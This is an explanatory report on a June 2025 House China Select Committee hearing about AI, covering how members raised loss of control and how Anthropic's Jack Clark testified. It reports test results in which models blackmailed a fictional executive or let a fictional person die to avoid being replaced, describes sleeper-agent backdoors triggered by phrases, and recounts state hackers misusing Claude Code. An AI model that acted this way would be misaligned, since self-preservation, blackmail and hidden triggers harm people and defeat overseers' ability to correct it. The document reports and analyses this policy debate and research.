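# The June 2025 House China Select Committee Hearing on AI, AGI and Loss of Control

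## The committee, the witnesses and what Congress was arguing about in June 2025

On 25 June 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The hearing lasted an hour and forty minutes and was about how the United States could keep its lead over China in artificial intelligence. Three witnesses testified: a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, a lobbyist who had earlier worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, and a scholar of military strategy.

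The House Select Committee on China's advance notice, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), announced a hearing to examine how America could "outpace authoritarian regimes like the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. The notice did not mention AI systems that people might fail to control, but members of both parties and two of the three witnesses raised that possibility.

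### What the Select Committee can and cannot do

The China Select Committee's official title gives its subject as "Strategic Competition Between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party". The House created it on 10 January 2023 by 365 votes to 65, as the trade association MSCI reported in *U.S. House Creates New Committee On Competition With China* (2023). Kevin McCarthy, then the Republican Speaker, told the House that falling behind "Communist China" was one of the greatest worries about the future, according to Roll Call's *House finds bipartisan agreement on a China-focused committee* (2023). Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, the committee's first chairman, drew a comparison with the Cold War on the first day. In his floor speech, *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* (2023), he recalled the diplomat George Kennan's 1946 argument about the Soviet threat and called the Chinese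 Communist Party an even greater test.

The House normally sends a bill to a standing committee with jurisdiction over its subject, which can amend the bill and vote to send it to the full House. The Select Committee can't do either, because its founding resolution, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), denies it legislative jurisdiction and makes investigating and recommending policy its "sole authority". It can hold public hearings, publish reports and issue subpoenas, which compel people to testify or hand over documents.

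The House renewed the committee for 2025 and 2026 and rewrote its mandate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). The original mandate was to investigate China's "progress" and its competition with the United States. The new one is to recommend ways of "countering" Chinese threats, including ideological ones, with final reports due by 31 December 2026. Neither mandate covers AI safety, so a member who worried that American systems might escape American control had no official reason to raise it at the hearing without some link to China.

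The Select Committee cannot pass bills, but it can help shape them. It worked on TikTok legislation in its first two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Four New Republicans Added to House China Panel Amid US Tensions* (2025). Its members can also introduce bills as individual legislators. On the day of the hearing, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who took over as chair in 2024, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the ranking member (the committee's senior Democrat), introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. The bill would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. It then had to go through other committees, as would any bill a member proposed about loss of control.

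The committee had 24 members in 2025, 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats. The Office of the Speaker's *The Select Committee will continue under the leadership of Chairman John Moolenaar* (2025) lists the Republicans, and the Congressional Record's *Appointment of Members to the Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* (2025) lists the Democrats. The official transcript, the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records eight members from each party at the 25 June hearing.

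### How a hearing works

The House Select Committee on China's *Rules of the Select Committee* sets out the hearing procedure. Witnesses should file a written statement at least two business days before the hearing, and those from outside government should also disclose related federal contracts and foreign payments. At the hearing, the chair and ranking member make opening statements, and then each witness speaks for up to five minutes. The written and spoken statements are separate parts of the record and may differ.

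Members then question the witnesses, alternating between the parties. Each member has five minutes, including the answers, so a long reply to the first question may leave no time for a second. The minority party has the right to choose at least one witness.

Members have a week to submit questions they had no time to ask as "questions for the record", which witnesses answer in writing. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, ran out of time while asking about norms for military AI and requested a written reply from the Anthropic witness. That reply, *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), is dated 10 September, eleven weeks after the hearing. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, also ran out of time and had to leave for the record her question about whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems.

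### The three witnesses

Jack Clark was co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He began as a technology journalist, writing for publications including *The Register* and *BusinessWeek*, then became policy director at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He also writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter with more than 100,000 readers, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. In March 2026 Anthropic announced that he would become Head of Public Benefit and lead a research group called the Anthropic Institute.

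Clark was the only witness whose employer builds the technology under discussion, and that employer, Anthropic, had a commercial interest in his advice. His written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), urged federal agencies to adopt AI faster. It also described Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, as already in use across all 18 US intelligence agencies. The statement therefore combined safety recommendations with a case for buying Anthropic's products, though this doesn't make his warnings insincere.

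Mark Beall was president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network. According to his Federation of American Scientists biography, *Mark Beall, Jr*, he had been the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and co-wrote a report for the State Department on the risks of the most advanced AI. Gladstone AI, a company he co-founded, produced the report, which the State Department had commissioned in October 2022, according to VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*. The same article covered Beall's launch of a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

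The AI Policy Network is a small lobbying group that works mainly on loss of control. *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, a 2025 funding appeal by its chief operating officer, Starr, said that much of the group's focus was on "reducing the risk of humanity losing control" to AI systems. The group had received $629,000 in twelve months, all from individuals. Over the previous year, it had also held more than two dozen private events with influential members of Congress, usually dinners, split about evenly between the parties. Starr did not list the guests, so it is unclear whether any of them sat on the Select Committee, but the idea already had advocates lobbying Congress.

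Thomas Mahnken was president and chief executive of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (Mahnken, 2025) describes the center as an independent, nonpartisan institute for research on national security strategy and investment. He had been a deputy assistant secretary of defence from 2006 to 2009 and served 24 years in the Navy Reserve, including tours in Iraq and Kosovo. The center's biography, *Thomas G. Mahnken*, lists his specialities as future warfare, long-range planning, military innovation and China, but not AI. He treated AI as one more technology over which great powers compete.

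### AGI, superintelligence, misuse and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Krishnamoorthi's definition at the hearing also included the ability to act without human intervention. This is a separate property, because a program could match people at intellectual work and still act only when someone typed a question.

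Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that AI companies plan to pursue superintelligence once they have AGI. Clark preferred Anthropic's term, "powerful AI", for systems well beyond those of 2025. He compared it to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought companies might be able to build it by late 2026 or early 2027.

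Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Some people use the word to mean matching human values in general, which is harder because people disagree about values.

The most important distinction for this hearing is between misuse and loss of control. In misuse, the system does what a person tells it to do, and the harm comes from that person's purpose. An example is a chatbot giving a usable answer to someone who asks how to make a biological weapon. Clark's written statement described a test that illustrates loss of control. Anthropic set up its Claude Opus 4 model as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair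 to avoid being replaced, although nobody had asked it to blackmail anyone.

Clark classed the blackmail as an "accident" risk, meaning an action the system's creators did not intend. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The blackmail was not yet loss of control, because the company was imaginary and the researchers could end the test at any time.

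The two dangers need different remedies. Keeping advanced chips from a hostile government limits what that government can do with AI, but it does not by itself help a country whose own AI system has stopped following instructions.

### Chips, DeepSeek and the fight over state laws

China was on members' minds in 2025 partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1 in January. R1 is a "reasoning" model, which works through a written chain of steps before it answers. In his statement, Clark called it the first easily accessible model of that kind, though Anthropic estimated from its own tests that it was about six months behind the best American systems. The release alarmed investors, and Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, lost about $600 billion in market value (McKenna, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, 2025).

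The Select Committee investigated DeepSeek and published its findings on 16 April as "DeepSeek Unmasked". The committee's accompanying statement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), accused the company of funnelling Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party and slanting information to suit the party's propaganda. The report also said that DeepSeek ran on Nvidia chips subject to US export controls, according to the law firm Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report* (2025). Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Nvidia asking about customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Nvidia replied that it follows the government's directions "to the letter", according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025).

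Export controls restrict sales abroad of advanced chips and related technology. The United States had limited China's access to the best AI chips since 2022, and Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell there. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for the H20 as well, which could cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, the former National Security Council official David Feith (2026) said that the administration reversed course in July, and argued that the H20's memory bandwidth made it useful for running AI on a large scale, whatever its other limits.

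In June the controls were still in force but were being evaded, and two bills aimed to close the gaps. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to carry a mechanism that verifies their location, to detect smuggling. The Remote Access Security Act would stop Chinese users from renting the same chips through cloud services. The second bill had cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025). NYU Tandon also quoted a skeptic of this approach, Julia Stoyanovich, director of the university's Center for Responsible AI, who had told a House science panel that a cold war over AI benefits nobody, because people find different and cheaper ways to do things.

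The other argument in Congress that week was over state AI laws. In May the House had passed a large tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. By 25 June the bill was before the Senate, which struck the clause out the following week. Supporters of the moratorium said that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down. Thierer (2025) made the free-market case to a House subcommittee in May, saying that America's AI innovators were "getting squeezed". Opponents pointed out that Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state ones. At the hearing, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked the witnesses whether going without a moratorium would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

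### Earlier hearings on catastrophic risk

Congress had heard warnings about AI catastrophe before. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong", and he proposed a licensing agency. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. That July, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell spoke at length about loss of control before the same subcommittee.

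When Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee two years later, in May 2025, the hearing was called "Winning the AI Race" and was mostly about chips, electricity and China. He now said that requiring government approval before companies released their models would be disastrous.

People who follow AI risk expected the June hearing to resemble earlier ones. But the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". That claim is easier to defend about the members than about the testimony, since Bengio and Russell had already appeared before Congress in 2023. Although the hearing was about beating China, several members came with their own questions about AI systems that disobey.

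## What was said at the hearing about losing control of AI

Fourteen members spoke at the hearing, and four of them raised the possibility of AI acting outside human control. The four were Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Jill Tokuda and Republicans Neal Dunn of Florida and Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The committee's transcript also lists Carlos Gimenez and Greg Stanton as present, but neither spoke.

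This count includes members who described, in a statement or a question, an AI system doing something that its makers or operators did not intend and might be unable to stop. It excludes members who talked only about dangerous uses of AI, or about AGI or ASI as a prize that some country will win. The system could be American or Chinese, and the four members who met this rule differed a good deal on which they had in mind.

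| Member | Whose AI was the danger | Answer at the hearing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (D) | American and Chinese | Clark confirmed that a model had let a person die in a test | No release until a system is known to be safe; the AGI Safety Act |
| Dunn (R) | An American model, then Chinese ones | Clark: American companies publish their safety research | Keep publishing; study Chinese models closely |
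| Tokuda (D) | Any country's, including America's | None | None |
| Moran (R) | Any AI that does its own research, but he wanted a limit for China | Beall: the danger starts when AI builds its successors | Government testing; intelligence on Chinese AI |

### Krishnamoorthi on rogue AI and the AGI Safety Act

Krishnamoorthi raised loss of control late in his opening statement, after discussing a therapy chatbot, a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun and DeepSeek's handling of American data. He played a film clip that he said was from *The Matrix* and showed the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". thezvi recognised the army as copies of the villain Smith and complained that the clip was not from that film.

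Krishnamoorthi then turned to China, which he said was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" that would end in the surveillance and suppression of Americans. He treated this and the clip as a single "nightmare scenario", although the clip showed loss of control and China's use of AGI against Americans would be misuse.

Krishnamoorthi's remedy did fit the film, and it didn't depend on China. He said nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until "we know it is safe". He was working on a bill, the AGI Safety Act, that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. He called this "just common sense", and thezvi agreed but pointed out that nobody knows how to ensure either. Krishnamoorthi did not say who would judge whether a system was safe, or by what test. A rule about release would also not cover a system that a company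 used only internally, and a company might well do that with an AI that designs other AIs, the kind Moran asked about later.

Krishnamoorthi spent most of his five minutes of questioning on DeepSeek and chips. He showed the committee that when his staff asked Claude and DeepSeek for a blog post promoting anorexia or bulimia, Claude refused and DeepSeek wrote one. He said Claude's refusal "is how AI should work".

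Krishnamoorthi ended with an experiment that Anthropic had published the week before. He said Anthropic had created an AI named Alex and told it that a human named Kyle wanted to replace it with another model. Alex was a role that the researchers gave to existing models. Krishnamoorthi said that Alex "chose to save itself" when given the opportunity to let Kyle die, and he asked Clark to confirm this. Clark replied that Anthropic puts its models into extreme situations to examine their safety, and that they sometimes take actions the company then has to study and publish research on. Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes", and Clark replied, "Correct".

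The exchange ended there. Krishnamoorthi was due at another committee, and nobody later asked how often the models had let Kyle die or what Anthropic had done about it. Nobody compared the two demonstrations either, although both involved Anthropic's technology. A model's refusal to promote anorexia shows that it can resist a bad request from a person, but we learn very little from it about what the model will do when nobody has asked for anything bad, which is what the Kyle test was meant to examine.

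### Dunn on blackmail and sleeper agents

Dunn had read about the blackmail test in one of Clark's newsletters. He stressed that it was only an experiment, but he had noticed that Claude used the damning information without appearing to check whether it was true. He didn't like the idea that "my computer could turn on me" and use his banking data, or whatever else it had. "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" he asked.

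Clark told him that he shouldn't be. He said the companies building the technology do this safety research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with parts of the government. He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He added that Americans would hear about such behaviour in American models but not in Chinese ones, "which is where severe risks could come from".

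Clark didn't really answer Dunn's question. Dunn wanted to know whether his computer might turn on him, and Clark told him, in effect, that he would be able to read about such behavior. Publishing test results is useful, and Dunn could ask his question only because Anthropic had published this one. But publishing a result doesn't fix a model that sometimes resorts to blackmail. thezvi supported the call for more publishing and more study of Chinese models, but found no explanation in it of why Dunn shouldn't worry.

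The government was also doing less of this research than Dunn might have supposed. Near the end of the hearing, Clark told Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, that the voluntary testing agreements were then based on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and for some forms of cyberattack. Those are mostly tests for misuse. In his opening statement, Clark had urged the government to invest in testing for problems like the blackmail as well, which suggests that CAISI was not yet doing much of that testing.

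Dunn followed up by asking whether a Chinese system could go into "a sleeper mode", behaving one way for six months and then another way. Clark said yes. Anthropic's research had shown that a developer can train a model to seem harmless until it meets a trigger word or phrase, and then to do something else, such as writing insecure computer code. Such triggers are very hard to detect. Clark estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to test a single model for one, so he said the spread of Chinese models was a threat that would be very expensive to check.

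The conversation began with Dunn's computer and Claude, an American model that had done something its makers did not intend, and ended with a Chinese model designed to harm its users. The Chinese case is closer to sabotage than to loss of control. The obvious precaution is not to install the model, but avoiding Chinese software would not address the problem with Claude.

In his written statement, Clark had also concluded from the sleeper-agent research that some risks are difficult to test for, so there is "a need for trust in AI model developers". That conclusion favors developers like his own company. The difficulty of testing also complicates his answer to Dunn, because a hidden trigger would be just as hard to find in an American model.

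"I am not sure I feel a lot better", Dunn told Clark. He then asked Mahnken about strategic mistakes that Congress might make "in the AGI world", and about red lines in Chinese AI. On red lines, Mahnken worried that Chinese commanders might "let the algorithms do the deciding for them". Those commanders would be choosing to give up control, which is a problem of military judgement more than of AI systems acting against instructions.

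### Tokuda's unanswered question

Tokuda, the twelfth of the fourteen questioners, first asked Clark about proposed cuts to federal agencies, including up to 20 per cent of the workforce at NIST, CAISI's parent body. She then asked whether companies like Anthropic should help pay for the infrastructure they rely on. With her time nearly gone, she turned to something she called "a bit existential".

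She addressed Beall, whose testimony had persuaded her that ASI was one of the largest existential threats the country faced. She said people were still struggling to manage existing models that make things up and behave unpredictably, and that those were probably the simplest systems anyone in the room would ever have to deal with. She asked him whether authoritarian states such as China or Russia might lose control of their own advanced systems, whether that could have global consequences regardless of how well Americans managed theirs, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could give rise to an independent AGI or ASI "actor" that the whole world would have to contend with.

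Tokuda's second question was awkward for a hearing about winning, because it concerned China failing to control AI, while most of the discussion that morning assumed that the danger was China succeeding with it. If a system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could do damage in Hawaii, an American lead would not be enough to protect Americans, and the United States would have an interest in how careful Chinese developers were. Her third question extended the concern to American developers.

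She asked the panel to answer for the record, and Moolenaar approved the request. The official transcript has the line "The information follows" where the answer should go, with nothing after it.

Clark's written answers of 10 September cover two questions from Seth Moulton and five from Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat who was not among the members recorded as present. Stevens asked about DeepSeek's missing safeguards, testing by NIST, loopholes in export controls, open-source models and the government's own use of AI. The document contains no question from Tokuda and no reply to her. No answer from Beall or Mahnken appears to be public either, although one may exist in the committee's files.

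It's not clear why this happened. Moulton had asked Clark by name for his written reply, but Tokuda spoke to Beall and then asked "the panelists" in general, so each witness may have left the question to the others. It's also possible that nobody sent them the question.

The closest thing to an answer to Tokuda's question came in Beall's opening statement, before she asked it. He said that the world could face a crisis if any nation developed ASI under present conditions, "particularly a hostile Nation like the PRC". This partly answers her question about China and the United States, but Beall didn't explain how a state might lose control of a system or what other countries could do afterwards. thezvi was grateful that Tokuda had raised the subject at all, and thought it strange that she had put two others ahead of it.

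### Moran on AI that does its own research

Moran spoke next and began optimistically, saying that American innovators were better than anyone else's and would win "if we will just get out of the way". He asked Clark what was the most important thing the country was failing to do. Clark named electrical power first, then compute and government capacity to develop standards and assure safety.

Moran then said that programmers wrote each rule that older software followed, but an AI system in effect writes its own rules as it learns to answer questions. He understood that such systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, and would solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control". He asked how the United States could best use this ability while keeping Chinese systems from acquiring it.

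There is some tension in that question, because if people can't control an AI that does its own research, it will be difficult to harness in the United States as well as in China. *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (2025), a forum post from the same week, credited Moran with the view that automated AI research is risky and that letting China achieve it would be dangerous.

Clark said the intelligence agencies urgently needed resources to find out how advanced Chinese systems were and whether they could do AI research. He also said the government should work with American companies to understand the risks at home. As an example, he said nobody would want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its own successor.

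The example shows why a rare fault matters more once AI designs new models. When people build each new model, they have a chance to notice the fault and train it out. A model that builds the next one might pass the fault on, or might choose a design that people find harder to inspect. Clark did not explain this in the time he had. He finished by saying that the country must work on these safety issues "or else, you will lose the race".

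Moran also asked where the red line was that "we cannot allow the Chinese" to cross. Beall said that AI systems "are not really built. They are grown", and that the work was closer to alchemy than to science because nobody can open up a system and reason through its details. He drew the line at the point where an AGI-level system could take control of its own destiny and build its successors, calling this "the very clear red line in which the danger starts". He said the government had to get involved in testing and evaluation at that point and needed people who understood what was happening.

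Moran had asked for a line for China, but Beall's answer applied to AI systems in any country: the line was the point at which an AI can build its successors. He did not make the danger depend on who owns the data centre. If the danger starts at that point, it starts in whichever country gets there first, and the purpose of the hearing was to make sure that country was the United States.

Clark's written statement included figures that bear on who was closer, though nobody mentioned them at the hearing. Anthropic had tested how well AI models could write code to speed up the training of another language model. DeepSeek's updated R1 achieved a median speedup of 8.5 per cent, Claude Opus 4 achieved 200 per cent, and an experienced human engineer achieved 400 per cent. On this measure, which Anthropic chose, the American model was about halfway to the human engineer and the Chinese model was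 far behind. But this is only one of the many tasks in AI research, and a model that does it well may still be unable to design a successor.

Moran told Beall, "I absolutely agree". He called automated research a critical red line, compared the moment to the days when America became a superpower, and repeated that "we have to win this race".

### What the other ten members talked about

The other ten members spent their time on more familiar subjects. Moolenaar asked about chip smuggling, the lessons of Cold War export controls and how to attract foreign talent safely. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, said that Chinese laboratories were copying American work, and asked how to deny China access to technology without hurting allies. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, spoke mainly about energy. He said that China had built more than 400 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, compared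 with just over 50 in the United States. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked about the risks of putting data centres abroad and whether safety work would slow the country down.

Two Democrats, Khanna and Shontel Brown of Ohio, focused mainly on jobs, and Brown wanted more investment in training workers. Darin LaHood asked about the moratorium on state AI laws, and André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, asked about propaganda and deepfakes. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, described a Chinese military system that he said could produce 10,000 battle plans in under a minute, and asked whether America was ready for an AI-accelerated cyberattack. Moulton wanted international norms for military AI.

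A looser rule would add some of these members to the four. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a Transformer newsletter report from that week, also cited Johnson, Khanna and Moulton as evidence that Congress was taking AGI and its risks seriously. Counting those three, who are all close calls, would bring the total to seven out of fourteen.

Johnson told the witnesses that their testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He didn't say which part was frightening, and he concluded, "We have got to win". Moulton called for an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to restrain foreign governments, limiting "what our adversaries might do with AI at the extremes". Beall, in reply, brought up ASI and said the United States needed to know what it wanted on that subject. He had just compared people to snails next to such a system when Moulton's time ran out.

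Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require verification by an independent third party. Such a requirement could cover loss of control as easily as misuse, but he never mentioned a system that disobeys. Clark thought it was too early to decide whether testing should be compulsory, because people first had to design the tests and agree on them, ideally within a year. This exasperated thezvi, who thought the right answer was simply "yes", since a government can start moving towards mandatory checks before it has settled every detail.

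Torres talked about artificial superintelligence (ASI) without raising the risk of losing control of it. He called for AI dominance to be the country's highest strategic priority, pursued with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He predicted that the first country to reach ASI would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. This prediction depends on that country being able to control its ASI, which Torres took for granted. Tokuda, speaking about half an hour later, did not make that assumption.

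Loss of control took up a small part of the hearing, even counted generously. Four members' questions about AI escaping control, together with the answers, fill roughly 135 of the transcript's 1,270 or so numbered lines of questioning, a little over a tenth. Krishnamoorthi, Beall and Clark also touched on the danger in their opening statements. Much of the rest of the hearing was about how to stay ahead of China. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* presented the hearing as a debate over how far caution might slow America down, which is closer to Johnson's questions than to Tokuda's. Later that week, the House Select Committee on China wrote in *The US Must Win the AI Race* that the hearing had focused on the Chinese Communist Party's development of AI, its research and military uses, and "America's tech future".

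## Anthropic's position: win the race, and make the technology safe

Jack Clark agreed with the committee that the United States had to beat China to powerful AI, but in his written statement he called winning the race "necessary but not sufficient", because "we have to get safety right". He had already told a reporter that America would have "a whole pile of other work" to do, according to Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025).

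### Clark's argument

Clark's argument started from his estimate that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, about eighteen months after the hearing. He was firmer with Darin LaHood, telling him that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026. If he was right, Congress had very little time. Chips that China bought in 2025 would still be running when powerful AI arrived, and a government testing body that took five years to build would be finished too late.

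Clark also held that AI systems reflect the societies that build them. Systems from authoritarian countries would be "imbued with authoritarianism", whatever their builders wanted. His best evidence was a test in which Anthropic asked DeepSeek's R1 to moderate online content with very few instructions about what to allow. R1 followed the Chinese government's known restrictions, but it was also harsh on posts that criticised human rights abuses by other governments, including Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. A model that had only memorised the topics banned in China would not do that, so R1 seems to have learned more generally to protect governments from criticism.

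But that evidence concerns a Chinese model, and Clark's claim was also about American ones. A model can evidently fail to absorb the values of the people around it, since nobody at Anthropic wanted Claude to blackmail people and American society doesn't approve of blackmail.

Some of the danger would remain even if America won. Clark argued that the risk of misuse and accidents made AI "a proliferation problem" as much as a contest between great powers. Every additional country or company that has the technology adds to the danger, even if it is six months behind the leader. That is why Clark could say that America was well positioned to win and still want tighter limits on China's chips.

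Finally, he said of accidents like the blackmail that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

Clark's three requests to the government included strengthening export controls on chips and restricting exports of certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Without such controls, he warned, the data centres that train the best models could move overseas, as the solar panel and battery industries had.

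Clark also asked Congress to invest in testing at CAISI, both for national security dangers and for "further afield" ones like the blackmail. He said the tests should stay confidential so that developers can't game them. He pointed out that R1 had looked close to the best American models on some public tests, but not on Anthropic's own.

Clark's last request was for federal agencies to adopt AI faster. He wanted the government to find every task in which its employees process text, images, audio or video and give them AI for it, which would mean an assistant for nearly every federal worker. Agencies would approve "model families" rather than each new version, and buy directly from AI companies instead of through intermediaries, who can delay a purchase by four months to two years. Clark argued that officials who use AI will understand it better. That is probably true, but this request has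 the weakest connection to safety.

### What "we can manage it at home" assumes

Clark told the committee that models from every major AI lab behaved like Claude in similar tests, then said that Americans could manage the problem at home. If anything, the test results are a reason to doubt that American labs can manage it. When rival companies' models all misbehave in the same way, the cause probably lies in training methods that they share, and a lab doesn't avoid the problem by being American.

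Clark's argument needs another premise, which depends on what "manage" means. If it means that developers can fix the fault, he had to show that companies can reliably remove such behaviour before release once they find it, but his statement describes only finding it.

"Manage" could also mean that Americans have power over the companies concerned, which makes better sense of the contrast with China. Congress can call Anthropic to a hearing, and it could pass a law to stop the company from releasing a model. It has no such power over DeepSeek. But Congress had not passed such a law. Clark told Ritchie Torres that the Manhattan Project was partly a false analogy for AI, because private companies had built the leading systems. The government did not run their laboratories. Anthropic signed a testing agreement with NIST in August 2024, but Clark wrote that under it the company "retains full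 autonomy over when and whether to release" its systems.

So the missing premise is that American companies will voluntarily hold back a dangerous model, or that the government will make them. In June 2025 the country was relying on the companies to do this voluntarily.

### State laws, outside checks and conflicts of interest

LaHood asked Clark whether there was a middle ground on the moratorium on state AI laws. Clark said there "must be a Federal solution", perhaps one based on transparency and on strengthening the safety and security of AI companies. Without one, he feared that an accident or a case of misuse would lead to "really, really extreme overregulation", which could damage the industry. Clark was presenting modest rules now as protection against severe ones later, a shrewd argument to put to a Republican who worried about a patchwork of rules. But he never told LaHood whether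 he supported the moratorium.

Seth Moulton said that if states lost all ability to regulate, Congress would lose the chance to learn from what they tried, and he noticed Clark nodding. Clark said that very powerful systems would arrive in "single-digit years" and that a federal framework would be ideal, but without one, "we should retain optionality to do something at the State level". In other words, he was against blocking state laws before Congress had a replacement. Moulton hoped his colleagues would remember this when they voted at the end of the week.

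Clark told Ro Khanna it was "too early" for compulsory outside testing. This is a reasonable argument, since a law that makes companies pass tests is only as good as the tests. He wanted companies, CAISI and experts from the intelligence and defence agencies to agree on the tests within a year, before powerful AI arrived.

However, if the tests were ready in June 2026 and powerful AI came at the end of that year, Congress would have only about six months to decide whether to make them compulsory and pass a law. Khanna had also suggested an easier option, in which the outside party might only verify the company's own standards, so nobody would have to agree on new tests. Clark did not respond to that suggestion.

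Ashley Hinson said that members of Anthropic's team had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, and in the Biden administration, and asked how the company managed potential conflicts of interest. Clark replied that Anthropic had "a simple goal", to win the race and make reliable technology, and that it worked with people from a variety of backgrounds. He described no procedure for handling conflicts. Her question did not cover the more obvious conflict, which was Anthropic's commercial interest in the policies it recommended, including restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

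### Whether Clark held back

Zvi Mowshowitz thought Hinson was treating a wish to avoid catastrophe as a conflict of interest, and he found Clark's answer "deeply disappointing". He credited Clark with saying "many very helpful things", but his larger complaint was that Clark repeatedly backed away when he could have told members something important. He was harsher about the company, writing that "Anthropic knows it is worse than you know" and that it hides this because it believes doing so is good strategy.

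Jobs are his clearest example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, but Clark did not mention this to Shontel Brown or Khanna. When Khanna asked what to do about jobs, Clark recommended collecting data. Khanna said data was fine and asked for other ideas, and Clark repeated that the country had to start with data. Mark Beall then told Khanna that people might become "unemployable".

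The best reply is that Clark volunteered a good deal. He brought up the blackmail in his opening statement, added that other labs' models did the same, and gave a date for powerful AI that could fall within the term of that Congress. He warned Nathaniel Moran about letting a model with a tendency to blackmail design its successor. He was also giving answers of a minute or so to a committee whose subject is China, and whose members may stop listening to a witness who sounds hysterical. Mowshowitz recognised this dilemma himself.

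Mowshowitz did not identify any secret that Clark had kept. Amodei's forecast was public, and Jill Tokuda mentioned both the possible job losses and Amodei's idea of a tax on AI companies' revenue to help offset them. The accusation of hiding information therefore looks too strong. Clark is harder to defend against the milder charge that he played things down, particularly with Neal Dunn, whom he told not to worry. Members could read Anthropic's forecasts themselves, but they needed a witness to tell them how seriously the company took those forecasts.

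### Anthropic's position from late 2025 to late 2026

In his written answers of September 2025, Clark still called for both winning the race and making the technology safe. He objected to the government's decision to license H20 chips for China and urged Congress to authorise CAISI permanently.

Anthropic no longer raised the safety of American AI when it next testified. On 2 December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, spoke to a Senate subcommittee about China's challenge to American leadership in AI. His *Statement for the Record* (Chhabra, 2025) called access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, the most important factor within American control. He recommended tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips and American models, and voluntary standards for "trusted AI". He raised misaligned behaviour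 only as a problem with Chinese models and did not ask for federal testing of American ones. The hearing's focus on China partly explains this, but Clark's hearing had also been about China.

Chhabra described a case of misuse that complicates Clark's account. In September 2025 Anthropic had detected what it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, against about thirty organisations. The AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. Clark had told the House that "careful testing and controls" could mitigate misuse of American models, but the hackers got past those controls and needed neither a Chinese model nor smuggled chips.

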